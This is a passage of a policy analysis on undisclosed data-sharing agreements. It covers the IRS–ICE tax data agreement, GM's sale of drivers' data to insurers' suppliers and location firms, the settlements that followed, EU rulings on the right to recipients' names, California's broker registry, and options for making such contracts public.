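The agreement exposes the people whose addresses are in the files to the risk of arrest and separation from their families, whereas the loss when a city overpays for software is spread across all its taxpayers. These people also had little choice about supplying the data. Linnet Taylor's account of data justice includes the freedom to opt out of a technology, but a worker who owes tax cannot lawfully opt out of the tax system. In 1976 a Senate committee said that tax information deserved essentially the same privacy as papers kept at home. Workers who filed while the IRS was repeating that promise cannot withdraw their addresses now that it has changed its position.

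The plaintiffs argued that sharing tax records with immigration enforcement discourages immigrants from paying tax. More than 100 Democratic members of Congress told the appeals court that it "threatens federal government revenues", according to Bloomberg Government's *Democrats Push Appeals Court to Keep IRS Data-Sharing Block* (2026). Judge Kollar-Kotelly found that interest and engagement had declined significantly at the Center for Taxpayer Rights, which helps people on low incomes for free. The center had moved resources into education and outreach to compensate, and the decline potentially put its federal funding at risk.

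That is good evidence of harm to one organisation, which is what the court needed, but weaker evidence about tax filing in general. People who stay away from a clinic may file on their own or pay someone to do it, and immigrants had many other reasons in 2025 to avoid anything that looked official. A better test would compare the number of returns filed with the special taxpayer numbers before and after the news broke, ideally in places with similar levels of immigration arrests.

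If such an effect exists, officials could cite it to argue for secrecy, since people who do not know about the sharing will keep filing and paying. But the government would then be collecting tax by hiding a risthat people would want to avoid. Secrecy would also work only if nobody found out, and newspapers reported ICE's first request within weeks. Accurate information might reassure some filers, because the memorandum is limited to addresses and to people under criminal investigation. ICE's request for data on 7 million people would reasonably worry them again.

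## Driving data sold to insurers' suppliers, and laws that make businesses name recipients

The tax-data agreement eventually became public because two government agencies had to defend it in court. General Motors (GM) sold records of its customers' driving under contracts with other companies, and freedom of information laws do not cover such contracts. Two of the buyers, LexisNexis Risk Solutions and Verisk, are data brokers that compile reports for insurers. Some drivers paid more for insurance as a result.

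In October 2026 GM agreed to pay $220 million to settle claims by 36 attorneys general, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's *Attorney General Ellison wins $7.1M from General Motors* (2026). Most of what outsiders know about the contracts comes from government lawyers' complaints, which no court has tested at trial. GM admitted no liability in the California Attorney General's *Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction*.

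### From the dealership to the insurance quote

The data came through OnStar, a GM service that connects a car to emergency help, navigation and other features. Dealers signed customers up at purchase, using a series of screens. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, objected particularly to the second screen. According to its *Complaint*, a single "I Accept" button covered both maintenance alerts and Smart Driver, a feature that awarded badges for good driving. The summary on the next screen listed the alerts but not Smart Driver. Wisconsin's justice department says, in WisBusiness' *DOJ* (2026), that dealership staff often accepted the terms for customers and received bonuses based partly on how many people they enrolled.

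The FTC's complaint and the Texas Attorney General's *Plaintiff's Original Petition* describe what happened next:

1. The car's software started with the ignition. It recorded hard braking, hard acceleration, speeds over 80 miles per hour and seat belt use, along with the time, the location and the vehicle's identification number.
2. When the driver switched off the engine, the car sent the records to GM, which passed some of them to its buyers.
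3. LexisNexis and Verisk used the identification number to link the events to a named person. Their reports typically covered six months of driving.
4. Insurers paid for access. Nine bought licences to Verisk's database and looked up the scores of hundreds of thousands of GM customers.
5. An insurer could then raise the premium, cancel the policy or turn the applicant away.

A record of hard braking does not include the reason for it. Someone who stopped for a child looks the same in the record as someone who was driving too close to the car in front. A driver could therefore have good grounds to dispute an accurate file.

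GM also sold location data separately. From 2018 it collected some cars' positions every three seconds and licensed them to Wejo, a British data company. After Wejo went bankrupt, GM made a similar deal with Jacobs, a Texas engineering consultancy. One contract required GM to expand the collection to about nine million vehicles. Wejo and Jacobs could license the data to others for purposes such as outdoor advertising and choosing sites for shops. GM approved each of these customers but did not tell drivers who they were. The data was detailed enough to follow one car as it circled a hospital's parking garage.

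### How drivers found out

Drivers discovered the sales through the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970. Under the act, an insurer that charges someone more because of a consumer report must tell them and name the company that supplied the report. The customer can then get a free copy of their file and dispute any errors.

On 11 March 2024 the New York Times described the case of Kenn Dahl, who drove a leased Chevrolet Bolt near Seattle. Dahl's premium rose 21% in 2022, and an insurance agent said that the LexisNexis report was a factor. Dahl requested the file and received 258 pages. About half of them covered the 640 trips that Dahl and his wife had made in the Bolt over six months, with times, distances and any sharp braking. The file did not show where they had gone, although the FTC says GM was sending LexisNexis precise locations. Drivers who obtained their own files could therefore still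 miss the most sensitive data GM had sold.

GM stopped supplying the two brokers on 20 March and closed Smart Driver in June. It kept sending driving events to Jacobs until 5 April and did not mention this in that month's press release about ending the feature. The attorneys general also allege that the OnStar app had told more than 370,000 drivers they were not enrolled in Smart Driver when they were. GM later removed these drivers from the programme without telling them about the mistake, and left their data with the brokers and insurers.

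Drivers could not rely on insurers' notices to learn about the sales, because an insurer sends a notice only after using a report against someone. California bans insurers from using this kind of data to set premiums, and insurers ordered no reports on drivers there, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026). The ban protected Californians from higher premiums, but it also kept them from receiving the notices that had alerted drivers elsewhere. Advertisers that buy location data have no legal duty to send a notice.

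In 2023 CalPrivacy, California's privacy regulator, asked GM how it disclosed driving and location data. GM mentioned recipients such as emergency services and companies that customers had chosen, but left out LexisNexis and Verisk.

### What the contracts held that the privacy notices did not

The complaints by the FTC, California and Texas make it possible to compare what GM told drivers with what it agreed with its buyers.

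| Subject | What GM told drivers | What GM and its buyers agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients | Mostly categories, such as dealers, research institutes and insurance providers the driver had authorised | Sales to Verisk, LexisNexis, Wejo and later Jacobs, whether or not the driver had authorised an insurer |
| Purpose | Feedback on driving, and safer and better services | A driver rating that the two brokers had to market to insurers |
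| Payment | In California, a denial that it sold behaviour or location data | Lump sums and a share of licence fees |
| Location | Collection during driving events, to give drivers feedback | Precise locations for LexisNexis; a ban on them in Verisk's contract |
| Growth | Nothing comparable | A yearly guaranteed payment from LexisNexis if GM supplied data from enough of the cars it sold |

The guaranteed payment gave GM a reason to enrol as many new customers as possible, which helps explain the pressure at dealerships. The Nebraska Attorney General makes similar allegations about payment and also alleges that GM told the buyers its customers had consented. A broker that relied on this assurance may have believed it was buying data from willing drivers.

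GM's contracts with the two brokers differed on location data. LexisNexis received the location where a driver turned off the ignition, which could reveal that someone had parked at a clinic, a mosque or a protest. LexisNexis did not use precise locations in its driver ratings, and Verisk had refused to accept them. When California's investigators asked GM why it had treated the two brokers differently, GM replied that the contracts required it. Anyone who could read both contracts would have had good reason to question why LexisNexis needed the locations, but a driver who knew only the brokers' names would not have known about the difference.

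Some terms affected people who had never owned a GM car. According to Texas, GM required Verisk to seek data from other manufacturers, and Verisk signed deals with Honda in 2017 and Hyundai in 2018. LexisNexis promised GM extra payments if any of four named manufacturers joined its database, though apparently none did. The Wejo contract also grew, and in December 2022 GM began supplying details of the radio stations its customers listened to.

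California estimates that GM made about $20 million from LexisNexis and Verisk. GM hoped to make more from the location business. Texas says Wejo aimed to make $3 million a month from licensing and owed GM 70% of that revenue. If Wejo had met its target, GM would have received about $25 million a year.

The complaints give different dates for the start of the sales. Texas dates the first Verisk agreement to October 2015, the FTC describes an amendment in December 2016, and California says GM began selling to both brokers in 2020. These may be different stages of the same dealings, but outsiders cannot check without the contracts.

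GM's 2019 privacy policy required written risk assessments, which should have exposed the problem before any outsider did. But the company could not find an assessment written at the time that covered its decision to sell data to LexisNexis and Verisk.

### What the settlements changed

The FTC proposed an order against GM in January 2025 and finalised it in January 2026 by a 2–0 vote. GM may not give drivers' location or behaviour data to consumer reporting agencies, such as LexisNexis and Verisk, for five years. For 20 years it must get drivers' express consent before collecting, using or sharing data from connected cars, with exceptions such as sending a location to emergency services. It must also let all American customers request a copy of their data and ask GM to delete it, according to the FTC. GM must let drivers turn off the collection of precise location data if their car has the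 technology to do so.

GM's settlement with California added a $12.75 million penalty, the largest under the state's privacy law at the time, according to Bloomberg Law's *General Motors to Pay $12 Million to End Driver Data Probe* (2026). GM must also delete driving data it has kept and report its findings on privacy risks to state agencies (Engadget's *GM agrees to pay $12.75 million to settle California lawsuit*).

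The settlement with the 36 attorneys general requires GM to collect less driving data, undergo internal and external privacy assessments, and train and oversee dealership staff. GM responded that it had ended Smart Driver in 2024 and since strengthened its privacy practices, according to *GM settles with 36 states for selling driver data* (Smalley, 2026). The Texas case continues.

The attorneys general say that GM sold the data of nearly 10.3 million drivers, according to Law360's *States Say GM Will Pay $220M To Settle Driver Privacy Claims*. The state payments total almost 12 times what GM reportedly earned from LexisNexis and Verisk, excluding income from location data. The deterrent is weaker than it looks because the sales remained hidden for so long. A company that expected regulators to discover only one such deal in 12 would still roughly break even. Requiring companies to disclose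 sales would make discovery more likely, which could deter them more than a larger fine.

None of the regulators announced a requirement for GM to publish its data contracts. The new consent rules will help drivers only if GM explains clearly who wants the data and why.

### The European right to recipients' names

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to tell people who will receive their data, but a privacy notice may list categories such as "insurance partners" instead of names. People can also request access to their data, and the reply must cover "the recipients or categories of recipient". For years companies could argue that this wording let them choose which to provide.

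The Court of Justice rejected that interpretation in *Österreichische Post* (C-154/21). In January 2019 a man asked Austria's postal company who had received his data. The company replied that it offered data to business customers for marketing and referred him to a website. After he sued, it listed types of recipient, including mail-order advertisers, charities and political parties. On 12 January 2023 the court held that a person who asks for the actual recipients is entitled to their names. A company may give categories instead only if it cannot yet identify the recipients or shows that the request is manifestly unfounded or excessive. The judges reasoned that people need the names to have errors corrected, object to the use of their data or claim damages.

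Under this ruling, a European driver could ask a carmaker for the names of its data brokers without waiting for an insurer to raise the premium. The driver could then ask each broker which insurers had received the file. But every company normally has a month to answer, so following the data from carmaker to broker to insurer could take three months even if all replied on time. The driver would also have to suspect something before starting, and would not learn what the companies had paid or promised one another.

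Evidence on compliance is mixed. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, published a review of access requests in January 2025. Regulators had heard from 1,185 organisations, and two-thirds of the participating regulators rated compliance as average to high. But the organisations were describing their own procedures, and probably made them sound better than customers find them. RW waited four years for a ruling on one question.

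The GDPR also entitles people to limited information about some agreements. Organisations that jointly decide why and how to use personal data are called joint controllers. They must agree who is responsible for each duty, such as answering access requests, and make "the essence of the arrangement" available to the people concerned. In 2018, the Court of Justice held that Facebook and the operator of a page on its site were jointly responsible for statistics about visitors. Facebook then published terms that divided the duties between itself and page operators, although German regulators considered them inadequate.

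The duty does not normally cover prices, and it does not apply to an ordinary sale in which the buyer decides independently how to use the data. Whether GM's contracts would count as ordinary sales is debatable. A carmaker that only sold records to a broker would probably not be a joint controller of the broker's ratings. But Texas alleges that GM developed the factors behind Verisk's driving score and required Verisk to build the database, so a European regulator could argue that the two companies had planned the use together. Companies that want to keep their terms private have a reason to describe a joint project as a sale.

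*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025, dealt with companies' claims that their methods are trade secrets. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court of Justice held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how Dun & Bradstreet had actually used her data. Giving her a complicated formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the outcome might be. A driver, for example, might be told that five fewer instances of hard braking would have produced a better score.

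If the company believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see. The judges also held that a country cannot have a general rule, as Austria did, that trade secrets override access requests. The ruling covers automated decisions and does not entitle anyone to see a contract between companies, but lawmakers could use the same procedure for disputes over contracts, so that a company claiming secrecy would have to persuade a regulator or court.

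### California's list of data brokers

California requires data brokers to register every year. The public registry, which opened in 2020, names the brokers but not their suppliers or customers. By May 2026 it had hundreds of entries, including GM, according to Bloomberg Law. Businesses must register if they sell data about people with whom they have no direct relationship, so a carmaker does not become a broker just by selling its own customers' data.

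Before 2026, a Californian who wanted brokers to delete their data had to contact each one. On 1 January 2026 the state opened the Delete Request and Opt-out Platform, where residents can send one request to every registered broker. Brokers had to start processing the requests on 1 August and must check for new ones at least every 45 days. The platform would not have solved the problem of driving reports. It does not cover data that a company collected directly from its own customers, and the law exempts brokers' activities to the extent that the Fair Credit Reporting Act covers them. That exemption probably includes most reports for insurers. Drivers can dispute errors in those reports under federal law but generally cannot have accurate records deleted on request.

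A law passed in 2025 requires brokers to also report, when they register, whether they sold or shared data in the past year with foreign actors, the federal government, other states' governments, law enforcement or developers of generative AI. They do not have to name the buyers. Knowing that a broker supplied the federal government is still useful, because a journalist can then send freedom of information requests to federal agencies, which often describe such purchases too vaguely for anyone to find them in procurement records. Disclosures about AI developers are less useful, because journalists have no similar right to request information from private companies.

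Many brokers have not complied even with simpler duties. Researchers at the University of California, Irvine, sent access requests to all 543 brokers on the registry and reported in 2025 that more than 40% had not replied. Some of those that replied asked for personal details they did not already hold, to verify the requester's identity. In the same year the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, two campaign groups, compared the registries of four states and found 291 companies that had registered elsewhere but not in California. Some may not have been required to register there, because the states define brokers differently.

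The penalty for failing to register is $200 a day. In January 2026 CalPrivacy announced a $62,600 fine for S&P Global, a financial information company that had been unregistered for 313 days. A fine of that size gives a small broker a reason to register but is too small to matter much to a large one.

Oregon since 2024 and Minnesota since 2025 have let residents ask a company for a list of the specific third parties to which it has disclosed personal data, while California's general right of access covers only categories of third parties. But a company in Oregon can choose to list every third party that has received any customer's data, and one in Minnesota can do so if it does not keep separate records for each customer. A driver might therefore receive a list of 80 companies without learning which had bought records of their trips.

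### Whether companies should publish the agreements

The argument about taxpayers' money does not apply to most private contracts, such as GM's deal with LexisNexis. Companies also have legitimate reasons for keeping terms confidential. If LexisNexis published what it paid GM, other carmakers could demand the same price, and Verisk could learn how much it needed to bid. A start-up might lose its only large customer if a bigger rival found out who that customer was.

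Insurers can also defend using driving data, since a careful 20-year-old may prefer a price based on driving to one based mainly on age. That is a good reason to offer such policies, but it does not justify hiding the sale of the data. GM had worked with insurers since 2005 on plans in which customers installed a tracking device and could earn a discount. Those customers knew they were being monitored and could decide whether the discount was worth it.

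The case for disclosure is that drivers are not party to the contracts under which their data is sold. They cannot refuse a sale or take their business elsewhere if they do not know about the sale, and they cannot correct a file they have never seen. Secrecy about partners was also less important to the companies than it might seem. GM's contracts required the brokers to market their databases to insurers, so the insurance industry knew about the trade even though drivers did not.

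At least four measures can make such agreements more visible, and the GM case gives some idea of how each would have worked.

| Approach | What a GM driver could have learned | What could have stayed hidden | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the recipients | That LexisNexis, Verisk and Wejo received data | Insurance use, payments and the reason for sending locations | Long lists of unfamiliar companies |
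| Publish a summary of terms | Recipients, types of data, purposes, resale and how GM earned money | Exact prices and wording | The company writes the summary and may mislead |
| File the contract with a regulator | Nothing, unless the regulator acted | Everything, from the public | The regulator needs staff to read what it receives |
| Publish the full contract | All the terms, including the difference between the two brokers | What the companies actually did | Exposes prices and encourages side agreements |

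Naming recipients costs companies the least, since they already need to know where they send data. But many drivers would not have guessed from the name LexisNexis, which is better known for legal research, that their braking could affect their premium. A summary would also have to state the purpose of sharing the data. It could explain that GM earned more when it enrolled more customers, without giving the price.

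Anyone relying on a summary alone would have to trust the company that wrote it. GM was publishing descriptions of its data practices, and in California it denied selling data that it was selling. Filing the full contract with a regulator would let the regulator check the company's account. If CalPrivacy had held the Verisk and LexisNexis contracts in 2023, GM's denial would have looked wrong immediately. The regulator could not read every contract closely, but it could check a sample and look up the others when someone complained.

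The United States requires listed companies to publicly file important contracts for investors, although they may redact terms that are not material and that they treat as confidential. This rule would probably not cover most data sales, because $20 million matters little to investors in a company the size of GM.

A closer precedent is a 2009 law that requires credit card companies to send regulators their marketing agreements with universities and alumni associations. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau publishes these agreements, which let banks pay for access to students and graduates, sometimes including their contact details. The card business survived their publication, though the number of agreements fell from more than 1,000 in 2009 to about 600 in 2012. Publication may have embarrassed some universities into ending their deals, but the same law restricted the marketing of cards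 to students, which could explain much of the fall.

For most data sales, a public summary with a confidential copy of the contract for the regulator seems a reasonable compromise, provided that the company files both before it sends any data. The case for publishing the full text, with prices removed, is stronger when a contract covers precise locations or helps another company decide who gets insurance, credit, work or housing. A single term in such a contract can affect millions of people, and outsiders may notice something an overworked regulator misses, such as one broker receiving locations that another has refused.

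Any of these rules would also have to cover sharing within a corporate group. GM, for example, has an insurance subsidiary. If the law applied only to contracts between separate companies, a carmaker could pass driving records to its own insurer and have no contract to publish.
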